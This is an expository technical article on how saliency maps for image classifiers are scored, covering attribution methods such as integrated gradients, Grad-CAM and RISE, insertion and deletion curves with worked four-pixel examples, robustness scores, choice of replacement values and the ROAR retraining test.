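# Evaluating saliency maps with robustness scores and with insertion and deletion metrics

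## Saliency maps and what a score for one should measure

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a number, the class score, for each class it has learned, such as "bird" or "sheep". A saliency map gives each pixel or region of the image an importance value for one of those scores. Overlaid on the image in colour, it is meant to show which parts the classifier relied on. The procedures that produce these maps are called attribution methods. Dozens exist, and two of them often mark different pixels for the same prediction, so researchers have devised automatic scores to grade the maps. Insertion and deletion scores are computed by adding or removing pixels in the map's order of importance and tracking how the class score changes. Robustness scores are computed by searching for the smallest change to the marked pixels, or to all the others, that flips the prediction.

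In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) discuss a photograph of two birds. ResNet50, a widely used neural network, gave it 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person", although the photograph shows no person. They computed a map for each class, and the map for "person" put most of its weight on the left-hand bird. In another photograph, of a flock of sheep, the same network detected a cow, and the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few black sheep. A developer who trusts that map will collect pictures of black sheep, which is wasted work if the network was responding to something else in the field.

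The two bird figures add up to more than 100% because that network scores each class separately. Many classifiers instead pass their raw scores S through the softmax function, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), which yields probabilities that sum to one. The probability of "bird" can then rise just because the raw scores of other classes fell. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore used the raw score to generate images typical of a class.

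### How attribution methods make a map

Simonyan and colleagues also proposed the plain gradient map. They computed the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass, and took the largest absolute value over the colour channels as the pixel's importance. A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel changes the score a lot.

Gradients fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference image, usually black, and averages the gradient along the straight line from it to the real image:

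IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the reference and F is the class score. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in f. In general, the values over all pixels add up to the whole change in the class score, F(x) − F(x′).

SmoothGrad (2017) addresses a different defect, the speckle in plain gradient maps, by averaging the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. Adding more noise makes the map less speckled, but the map then describes the original image less closely.

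Grad-CAM (2017) works on a late layer of the network, usually the last convolutional one, which holds a stack of small grids called feature maps. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. Enlarging such a small grid produces broad blobs. The deepest grid has only 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 cells in the networks that Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) examine in *SVD-Fusion CAM*.

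Other methods need only the classifier's outputs. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slides a patch across the image and records how far the class score drops at each position. RISE, the method behind the bird maps, multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of its masked image. A pixel is rated important if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask on a coarse grid and enlarge it smoothly, because switching single pixels on and off can change the score sharply for no meaningful reason.

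SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in 2017, uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It starts from the reference image, switches the features to their real values one at a time, and measures how much each switch changes the class score. It then averages each feature's contribution over every possible order of switching. The pixels of a 100 × 100 image can be switched in 10,000 factorial orders, so practical versions use a sample of them.

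Mask optimisation (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) searches directly for a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and uses that mask as the saliency map. The search lowers the class score as far as possible by removing the masked pixels, while penalties keep the mask small and smooth.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing ground truth

Plausibility is the degree to which a saliency map convinces a human viewer, and faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the classifier used. A map for "person" that highlights a bird looks implausible, but it can be faithful if the classifier relied on the bird. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a hypothetical system that explains a language model by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer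 is wrong. Users would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one.

Their rule counts against a popular check, which compares the map with a box or outline that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues had already objected that a classifier may recognise cows by the grass and cars by the road, in which case a correct map would score poorly against the box. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recently made this kind of comparison on brain scans. They divided the share of a map's weight that fell inside the tumour outline by the share of the image that the tumour covered, so a score of 1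 is no better than chance. The median was 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas, though the two kinds of tumour were of similar size. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas infiltrate the surrounding tissue and cause swelling, so the classifier may have used signs outside the outline. The outlines cannot settle this, because they record where the tumour lies, not what the classifier used.

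Inspecting the network's weights and intermediate values does not settle the question either, because none of them is a list of pixel importances. Even for a simple function, credit can be divided in more than one way. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), with both inputs at 0 in the reference and at 1 and 3 in the real case. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the reference to the real case. The Shapley calculation switches the inputs to their real values one at a time and gives each one half, since the output rises only at the second switch, whichever input that is. They call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. For real networks, they also could not think of an experiment that would show whether a map did badly in a test because of the attribution method, a misbehaving classifier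 or the unnatural images that the test creates.

Researchers can sometimes train a model to rely on features they have chosen, then check whether a saliency map finds them. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text in which the experimenters insert tell-tale words into the training data, confirm that the trained model uses them, and then look for those words at the top of the map. This check works only for models built for the purpose. For an ordinary classifier and an ordinary photograph, researchers usually have no known answer to compare the map with.

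### Necessary pixels and sufficient pixels

The remaining option is to test a consequence of the map. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, find that most existing scores are based on the same two consequences. If the marked pixels are the relevant ones, they should be necessary, meaning that disturbing them changes the output. They should also be sufficient, meaning that disturbing the other pixels doesn't change the output while the marked ones stay in place. Deletion tests necessity by removing the marked pixels, and insertion tests sufficiency by showing the classifier little else. The two robustness scores test the same properties with small perturbations instead of removal.

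A map can pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity, or the reverse. Suppose that either bird in the photograph is enough for a high "bird" score. A map that marks only the left bird passes on sufficiency, because that bird alone keeps the score high, but it fails on necessity, because the score stays high when the left bird is removed and the right one remains. Now suppose that the classifier gives a high score only when both a beak and a wing are present. A map that marks only the beak passes on necessity, because removing the beak lowers the score, but it fails on sufficiency, because the beak alone does not produce a high score. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that such tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently, which is false in both of these examples.

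Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the criteria conflict because the requirement of faithfulness is ambiguous. Marking a set of features can mean that the prediction depends on them (necessity) or that they are enough to support it (sufficiency). Shanklin and colleagues prove that a score for necessity and a score for sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A disagreement between deletion and insertion therefore need not mean that either is wrong, though either still could be. They leave open whether the choice of what replaces a removed feature is part of a score's definition or a source of error in measuring it.

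### Perturbations, penalties, areas and ranks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that changes the predicted class. Let δ be the change to each pixel and ‖δ‖ its overall size, for instance the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attack algorithm uses the classifier's gradients to search for a δ that changes the prediction while keeping ‖δ‖ as small as it can. The size of any perturbation it finds is only an upper limit on the smallest possible size, since the search may have missed a smaller one. Hsieh and colleagues note that finding the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks.

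They call that minimum "robustness", which is a property of the classifier's prediction at one image. Others use the word for a property of the map. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, cite work from 2018 on "interpretability robustness", the requirement that an explanation hardly change when the input hardly changes. From here on, "stability" means how little a map changes when the image changes slightly, and "robustness score" means only the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Robustness-Sr restricts the perturbation to the marked pixels (lower is better), and Robustness-S̄r restricts it to the others (higher is better). A robust classifier is one whose predictions change only under large perturbations.

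Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint to an optimisation to favour small, smooth or sparse solutions. To generate their typical images, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I that maximises S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where λ sets how much the class score must rise to offset an increase in pixel values. Mask optimisation commonly uses two penalties, one on the total area of the mask and one on its total variation (TV), the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. In a row of six pixels, the masks 0 0 1 1 0 0 and 0 1 0 1 0 0 cover the same area, but the first has a total variation of 2 and the second of 4, so the TV penalty favours the solid block. Without this penalty, the optimisation can produce a mask artefact, such as a scatter of dots whose own pattern disrupts the classification regardless of what the image shows.

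The area under a curve summarizes a series of measurements in one number. Suppose the class score is 1.0 for the full image, 0.2 with half the pixels removed and 0 with all of them removed. Joining the points with straight lines gives two areas, 0.5 × (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.30 and 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.05, for a total of 0.35. If the score were still 0.8 at the halfway point, the total would be 0.65, because a later fall leaves more area under the curve.

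Spearman rank correlation compares the order of two sets of values and ignores their sizes. It is +1 when the orders agree, −1 when one reverses the other and near 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If two maps rank four regions the same way except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Real maps often agree much less. Sarpong and Commey cite a 2022 comparison by Krishna and colleagues, across six attribution methods and four tasks, in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

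### The customary scores in 2026

Researchers who propose a new attribution method still have to report insertion and deletion scores, eight years after Petsiuk and colleagues proposed them. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use both to measure the faithfulness of their method because the curves need no annotation. They leave out two other well-known measures in which later work had found a flaw, and they interpret the curves with some caution because the model is tested on altered images unlike any it was trained on. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes deletion and insertion as widely used and trains a network to produce maps that score well on them.

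*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports insertion and deletion scores, along with a Spearman measure of stability, for nine methods on 200 photographs of birds. The insertion and deletion scores are areas under the curve, as percentages of the classifier's confidence on the full image. Grad-CAM has the best deletion score, 9.1, but comes sixth on insertion with 80.3. A method called SOP leads on insertion with 93.8, and the paper's own method leads on stability with 99.4%. The Spearman correlation between the deletion and insertion rankings works out at only about 0.11. Several of the nine are classifiers with explanations built in, so the comparison mixes differences between maps with differences between models. Even so, choosing a method by deletion score alone would give a different result from choosing by insertion score.

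## Computing insertion and deletion curves

To compute an insertion or deletion score, a researcher needs a saliency map, a classifier that returns a class score for any image, and a reference value to stand in for missing pixels. In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Sort the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Choose how many pixels to change at each step.
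3. For deletion, start from the original image and replace the next pixels in the order with the reference value. For insertion, start from an image made only of reference values and restore the next pixels to their original values.
4. Run the classifier before the first change and after every step, and record the class score each time.
5. Plot the recorded scores against the share of pixels changed, join the points with straight lines and compute the area underneath.

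They used black as the reference for deletion and a heavily blurred copy of the image for insertion. Their pseudocode starts the insertion curve with the class score of the original image, which is apparently a misprint for the score of the blurred image.

For the formulas, let x be the image, r the reference image, f the class score and K the number of steps. T_k is the set of pixels that come first in the map's order, up to step k. Write x[T] for the image that shows x at the pixels in T and r everywhere else. The insertion curve I and the deletion curve D are then

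I_k = f(x[T_k]) and D_k = f(x[all pixels except T_k]), for k = 0, 1, …, K

and with equal steps the trapezoids add up to

Insertion score = (1/K) × [(I_0 + I_K)/2 + I_1 + I_2 + … + I_{K−1}]

Deletion score = (1/K) × [(D_0 + D_K)/2 + D_1 + D_2 + … + D_{K−1}]

If f is a probability, both scores lie between 0 and 1. When the deletion curve stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0, the score equals the share of pixels removed before the drop. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) interpret a real score this way in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*. Their integrated gradients map of an albatross has a deletion score of 0.27, which they take to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely fails to recognize the bird. This reading is only approximate because real curves slope.

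In the 2018 tests with ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. Grad-CAM had 0.123 and 0.677, and occlusion had 0.142 and 0.662. RISE had the best score on both metrics, but its deletion score was only 0.016 better than Grad-CAM's, and some of the choices described below can change a score by more than that.

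### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels and the classifier looks only at pixels 1 and 2. One classifier returns 1 if either of them is present, and another returns 1 only if both are. A correct map ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4. A faulty map ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, with an irrelevant pixel in second place. Changing one pixel at a time gives these curves:

| Pixels needed | Ranking | Insertion curve | Insertion score | Deletion curve | Deletion score |
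|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 |
| 1 or 2 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 |

When the pixels are redundant, so that either is enough for the classifier, inserting pixel 1 alone takes the curve to its maximum. Both maps then get the same insertion score, and only the deletion score shows the mistake. When the classifier needs both pixels together, removing pixel 1 alone takes the curve to zero, so the deletion scores are the same and only the insertion score shows the mistake.

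Hama and colleagues derive a general formula that accounts for this pattern. They split the change in the class score into the effect of each feature alone and an interaction for each group of features, and show that an interaction counts only once the last feature in its group has changed. In the "or" classifier, restoring either pixel alone adds 1, and the interaction between them is −1. If pixel 1 is restored first, the +1 for pixel 2 and the −1 for the pair both take effect when pixel 2 is restored, so they cancel no matter how much later pixel 2 is ranked. In the "and" classifier, the only term is an interaction of +1, which counts once both pixels are restored.

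The same mechanism can penalise a map whose values are exact Shapley values. Suppose three features add 3, 2 and 1 to the class score on their own, but the first two overlap and together add 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley calculation divides the loss of 1.5 equally between those two, so the three features get values of 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Restoring them in that order produces class scores of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to 11. The order 1, 3, 2 has a better insertion score because it produces 3, 4 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5. Hama and colleagues regard neither the Shapley values nor the insertion score as wrong. The two disagree because a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many orders, while an insertion curve follows only one.

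With real photographs, the shape of the map also affects the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) compared maps of different coarseness for 1,000 ImageNet images and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. Its explanation is that insertion starts from an image with no evidence in it, so a map scores better if it brings in secondary evidence from several places. This is at most a tendency, since Grad-CAM had the best deletion score in the 2026 comparison of nine methods on bird photographs, even though its maps show broad blobs.

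### How the two scores are related

If insertion and deletion use the same reference value, the deletion score of a ranking equals the insertion score of the reversed ranking. Deleting the first k of n pixels leaves the last n − k visible, and inserting pixels in reverse order gives the same image after n − k steps. The two procedures therefore produce the same images in opposite order, so one curve is the other reversed and the areas are equal. In the "or" example, the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 has a deletion score of 0.375. Inserting in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 gives the curve 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, whose area is also 0.375.

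A stronger relation holds for an additive classifier, one whose class score is a sum of separate contributions from the pixels. If the score runs from 0 for the reference to 1 for the full image, the first k pixels add as much on insertion as they remove on deletion, so D_k = 1 − I_k at every step and the insertion and deletion scores sum to 1. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves a matching result for linear models, where the attribution methods that are optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion. In the four-pixel table, the sums are 1.25 and 1.5 for the "or" classifier and 0.75 and 0.5 for the "and" classifier, so neither is additive.

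*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) states that the insertion score equals 1 minus the deletion score for any classifier, provided both use the same reference. Its deletion formula removes the least important pixels first and records how much of the class score has been lost instead of how much remains. It therefore uses the same images as the insertion curve for the same ranking. For the "or" classifier, it gives 0.125 for both maps, which is 1 − 0.875, and misses the same mistake that insertion misses. The deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues removes the most important pixels first, and no such identity relates it to the insertion score of the same ranking unless the classifier is additive.

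Møller and colleagues also subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single combined score. In the four-pixel example, the difference is 0.5 for the correct map and 0.25 for the faulty one with either classifier, so it is lower for both kinds of mistake but doesn't show which kind occurred. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, Møller and colleagues report an average difference of 0.422 for RISE and 0.494 for their own method, which they trained on the insertion curve itself.

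Hama and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the insertion and deletion scores is zero for a random ranking, whatever the interactions, as long as both scores use the same reference. This follows from the reversal, because a random ranking is still random when reversed, so its expected insertion and deletion scores must be equal. Neither score alone has a fixed chance level, since the expected score of a random ranking depends on the classifier. In the example, a random ranking averages 0.71 on both scores with the "or" classifier and 0.29 on both with the "and" classifier, so an insertion score of 0.6 would be worse than chance with the first and far better than chance with the second.

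### Choices to fix before computing a score

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the reference value, the masking method and the number of steps together determine the series of images on which the score is computed. The reference value has a large effect by itself, but several less obvious settings also change the result.

**Step size.** In the "or" example, changing two pixels per step instead of one lowers the correct map's deletion score from 0.375 to 0.25, though the map and classifier are unchanged. When a step changes several pixels, their order within the step doesn't affect the score. Even a perfect map, whose curve falls from 1 to 0 at the first step, has a deletion score of half a step, which is 0.05 with ten steps and 0.005 with a hundred. Step size matters little when every method in a comparison uses the same steps, but it can make comparisons between published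 tables misleading. Xplique, a software library for explanation methods, uses ten steps by default, with a warning that the number "may drastically change the score". *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time.

On large images, equal steps of any customary size can be too coarse. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, note that the usual 1% step is 502 pixels on an image of 224 × 224. On an image of 8,192 × 8,192 it is about 671,000 pixels, ten times the area of the largest target in their synthetic test scenes. The first step can remove all of the evidence, in which case a map that ranks the evidence first scores no better than one that ranks it anywhere in the top 1%. Danese et al. instead space the steps logarithmically, with very small ones at the start.

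Some researchers stop before they have changed every pixel. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists earlier studies that stopped at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Xplique still offers a cut-off because, according to its documentation, the order of the unimportant pixels may not matter. A score from a shortened curve is not comparable with one from a full curve.

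Removing single pixels leaves a speckled image, while removing regions leaves larger gaps and needs fewer runs of the classifier. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), which tests classifiers of mineral grains, divides each image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It removes them in 20 steps, so each curve takes 21 runs. It also reports the area above the curve, for which higher is better, so a reader has to check the direction before comparing it with a deletion score.

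**Ties and signs.** Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which can leave much of the map tied, and the order of tied pixels then depends on the sorting routine. Danese and colleagues break ties in their own sparse maps by adding a small contribution from a second, denser estimate. Xplique's documentation advises against taking absolute values, because pixels that count against the class would then move up the ranking. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) ranks each pixel by its largest absolute value over the colour channels. Strongly negative pixels are therefore among the first that deletion removes, and removing them may raise the class score. When a map's signs are meaningful, keeping them fits the procedure better, since insertion is supposed to add the supporting evidence first.

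Insertion and deletion curves can plot either the probability or the logit, which is the raw score before softmax. Hama and colleagues show that if the logit is additive and the probability rises with it, as in logistic regression, the same ranking is best on both scales. The choice of scale can still change which of two imperfect rankings scores higher. Suppose the logit is −6 for the reference and four pixels add 6, 3, 2 and 1, which brings it to 6. Restoring the pixels in the order 3, 6, 2, 1 takes the logit through −3, 3 and 5. Restoring them in the order 6, 1, 2, 3 takes it through 0, 1 and 3. The first order has the larger area under the logit curve, 1.25 against 1.0, but the second has the larger area under the probability curve, 0.67 against 0.62, because the probability hardly changes once the logit is above 3. Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability, which keeps the score between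 0 and 1.

**Predicted or true class.** Petsiuk and colleagues follow the class that the classifier predicted for the original image. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* uses the image's labeled class. These are the same when the classifier is right. If it classifies a husky as a wolf with probability 0.9, the curve for "husky" starts close to zero and gives little information about why the classifier predicted "wolf". To explain an error, the map and the curve should both be for the predicted class. The class has to stay fixed along the whole curve, as Shanklin and colleagues specify, because a curve that switched to the most probable class at each step would stay high even after the probability of the original prediction had fallen.

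### Comparing scores from different classifiers

A classifier that gives its predictions a probability of 0.6 has lower curves than one that gives them 0.99, even if both use the same pixels. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) conclude in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* that the raw curves of classifiers with different calibration are not comparable, and they rescale the average curve by its own highest and lowest values. By default, the explanation tool ReX divides the areas under both curves by the classifier's confidence on the original image. Martino and Tschiatschek rescale the confidence so that the blurred image is 0 and the original is 1, and clip values outside that range.

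Rescaling each curve by its own maximum can distort comparisons between maps. If a map ranks distracting pixels highest, deleting them first may raise the class score from 0.8 to 0.9 before it falls. Dividing by 0.9 instead of 0.8 then lowers the deletion score, which makes the map look better, even though the rise should count against it. Martino and Tschiatschek avoid this by using fixed end points, which are the same for every map of an image.

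None of these adjustments removes a second difference between classifiers, the number of features they rely on. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two additive models of four features. The first model gives the features weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both models' outputs run from 0 to 1, and each feature's exact contribution is known. The correct ranking has a deletion score of 0.375 for the first model and 0.225 for the second, and insertion scores of 0.625 and 0.775. The second model gets better scores only because it relies on fewer features.

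Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the best and worst scores that any ranking could achieve for the same model and input, then reporting where the actual score lies between them. Both models above would then get a perfect result. Their experiments used language models, where the features are words. On the same data, the best attainable average drop in output was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. The correction changed which models appeared to have more faithful explanations. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared uncorrected scores across models.

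The correction takes a lot of computation for images. An exact search has to try every order, which Edin and colleagues did only for texts of up to 12 features. For longer texts they used a beam search, which builds the orders one feature at a time and keeps only a few of the best at each length. With an image cut into 49 regions and five orders kept, each search would take about 6,000 runs of the classifier, and the method needs two searches, one for the best score and one for the worst. The method is impractical for individual pixels. Researchers who compare classifiers on images therefore usually correct the height of the curves but not the difference in attainable scores.

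### Different maps with the same scores

The procedure uses a saliency map only to rank the pixels, so it ignores how large the differences between their values are. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) illustrates this with four versions of one map of a bird photograph, made by multiplying the map's values by different coefficients and applying a softmax. The versions range from a broad glow to a small bright spot. All four have identical insertion and deletion scores because the order of the values never changes, though a viewer would draw different conclusions from them about how much of the bird mattered.

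Three additional proposed measures are Sparsity, Deletion Correlation and Insertion Correlation. Sparsity rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and divides its maximum by its mean, so a map with one small bright area gets a high value. Deletion Correlation uses the same altered images as the deletion curve. It is the linear correlation between the drop in the class score at each step and the map's values for the pixels removed. Insertion Correlation does the same with the rises in the score during insertion.

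In the additive model with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a map with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 has the same insertion and deletion scores as a map with the values 100, 3, 2 and 1. The first map has a Deletion Correlation of 1 and a Sparsity of 2, while the second has 0.79 and 3.9. Sparsity alone cannot show which map is better, because it does not use the classifier. The first map is better by Deletion Correlation, because its values match the real effects.

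Redundancy is also a problem for the correlations. In the "or" example, removing pixel 1 causes no drop, and removing pixel 2 afterwards causes the whole drop. The natural map, which gives the two pixels equal importance, therefore has a Deletion Correlation of only 0.58. When Gomez and colleagues applied their measures to 11 combinations of classifier and map on bird photographs, Deletion Correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 and Insertion Correlation from −0.12 to 0.04. They stress that nobody had designed these methods to produce values proportional to the effects of removing or adding pixels, and they leave open whether such proportionality would benefit users.

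Martino and Tschiatschek use a measure from 2024, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which adjusts the curve using the map's values. At each step of insertion, it subtracts the gap between the share of the map's total value restored so far and the share of the class score recovered. For deletion, it adds the gap. In the additive example, the map with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 keeps its insertion score of 0.625, while the score of the map with the value of 100 falls to 0.43.

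Including magnitudes can change which method scores higher. On the network Inception-v3, Martino and Tschiatschek report a plain insertion score of 0.709 for their own method and 0.758 for BlurIG, a version of integrated gradients that follows a series of increasingly sharp images. With magnitudes included, their method scores 0.761 and BlurIG scores 0.735. They suggest that BlurIG's advantage on the plain scores may come partly from the blurred reference, which resembles the images BlurIG uses to build its maps.

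## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so an evaluator can only remove a pixel by replacing its value with a reference value. This causes two problems. If the pixel already equals the reference value, replacing it changes nothing, so neither score can measure its importance. A partly erased photograph also looks unlike the training data, so the class score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because evidence was removed.

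### Pixels that already equal the reference value

In 2020 Hsieh and colleagues proved that the first fault occurs with every classifier. Let r be the reference image, as before, and let S be the set of pixels removed so far. Suppose that pixel i is not in S and that x_i = r_i. Removing pixel i replaces x_i with r_i, which is the same value, so the image is unchanged and the classifier gives it the same class score. The proof for insertion is the same, because restoring pixel i puts back the value that was already there.

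Suppose a photograph of a black dog with a white collar has only four pixels, with the dog in pixel 1, the collar in pixel 2 and background in the other two. The classifier returns 1 if it sees both dog and collar, and 0 otherwise. With a black reference, removing the dog pixel changes nothing, so a map that ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 has a deletion score of 0.375 and an insertion score of 0.625. A map that ranks the dog last (2, 3, 4, 1) gets 0.125 and 0.875, the best scores possible. With a white reference, the dog-first map gets 0.125 and 0.875, and the dog-last map gets 0.875 and 0.125. Hsieh and colleagues warn that explanations optimised for a black-reference score often leave out dark objects, because replacing them with black changes little.

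Some attribution methods also miss pixels that match the reference. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the pixel and its reference value, so with a black reference every black pixel gets zero importance. Hsieh and colleagues prove the same for Shapley values computed against a single reference. If a map made with a black reference leaves out a black dog, a test that also uses a black reference therefore cannot detect the omission.

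Other replacements have the same fault, but it affects different pixels. Replacing pixels with grey leaves grey ones unchanged, and blurring hardly changes a part of the photograph that was already out of focus. Random noise seldom equals a pixel exactly, but noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 changes a mid-grey pixel by 0.25 on average and a black or white one by 0.5.

### Images unlike the training data

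*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy a network can lose because modified images are unfamiliar to it. When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs modified in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the evidence, and the original network lost accuracy largely because the images were unfamiliar.

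*Back to the Baseline* examines where on the insertion and deletion curves the altered images are unlike the training data. It measures this by the distance between an altered image and the nearest training image in the classifier's internal features. On average, 80% of the insertion score comes from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score comes from images close to it. Insertion starts from the reference image alone, while a deletion curve has usually fallen before the photograph becomes unrecognisable. A high insertion score may therefore mean mainly that the first few pixels the map selects make the image similar to the training data.

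The reference image is not neutral either. When a reference image replaced the whole photograph in the same experiments, the classifiers still predicted some class with confidence for most of the references tested. The outline of the removed region is a mask artefact that can also influence the prediction.

### The usual replacements

Black fill is easy to reproduce and contains nothing from the photograph. But it is biased against dark objects, creates hard edges around the gaps, and favors attribution methods that use black as their reference.

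Mean grey, the average colour of the training images, has the same hard edges but moves the bias from dark pixels to greyish ones. It also keeps the overall brightness closer to that of the training images. Many classifiers first subtract the mean colour from their input, so a value of zero after that step is mean grey, not black. A paper that reports a "zero" reference should therefore state whether it was applied before or after the subtraction.

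A blurred copy of the image avoids hard edges and preserves the colours and rough layout of the scene. But a weak blur can remove too little, leaving a large object recognisable, so the strength of the blur is another setting to report. Møller and colleagues use a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents an attribution method for the image classifier VMamba, uses a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

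Replacing pixels with uniform noise doesn't consistently leave any one colour unchanged, and the noise contains no trace of the photograph. But it produces a speckle that photographs rarely contain, and the score varies between random draws, so an evaluator should average over several. Adding noise to a pixel differs from replacing it with noise, because the result still depends on the original value.

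Generative infilling uses a second model to fill the gap with plausible content. The result looks the most natural, so it can put back the evidence the test was meant to remove. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a husky photographed on snow and a classifier that relies only on the snow. The infilling model replaces removed snow with more snow. When the test removes the dog, the model fills that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for the class. A correct map would then appear wrong. Hsieh and colleagues add that the scores inherit the generative model's biases, and that some domains have no accurate generative model.

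These drawbacks reflect a trade-off. *Back to the Baseline* compared references by how much they lowered the classifier's raw scores and how far they moved the image from the training data. Among the existing fixed references, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. The paper instead proposes optimising an image for each classifier so that the layer just before the output produces zeros, which leaves the final layer with no features as input. To keep the result closer to a natural image, the optimiser fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall.

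This reference achieved a better balance than the fixed ones, but it depends on an optimiser that may not find the best image. It also differs between classifiers, so a comparison of classifiers would use a different replacement for each.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with strange images by making them familiar. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

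1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets, using the original classifier.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the matching test set, and average over five training runs.
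5. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from a random ranking. A better map should cause a larger loss.

The new network is trained on images with mean-grey gaps, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. In the 2018 experiments, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals when passing them back through the network) did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad also did badly. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

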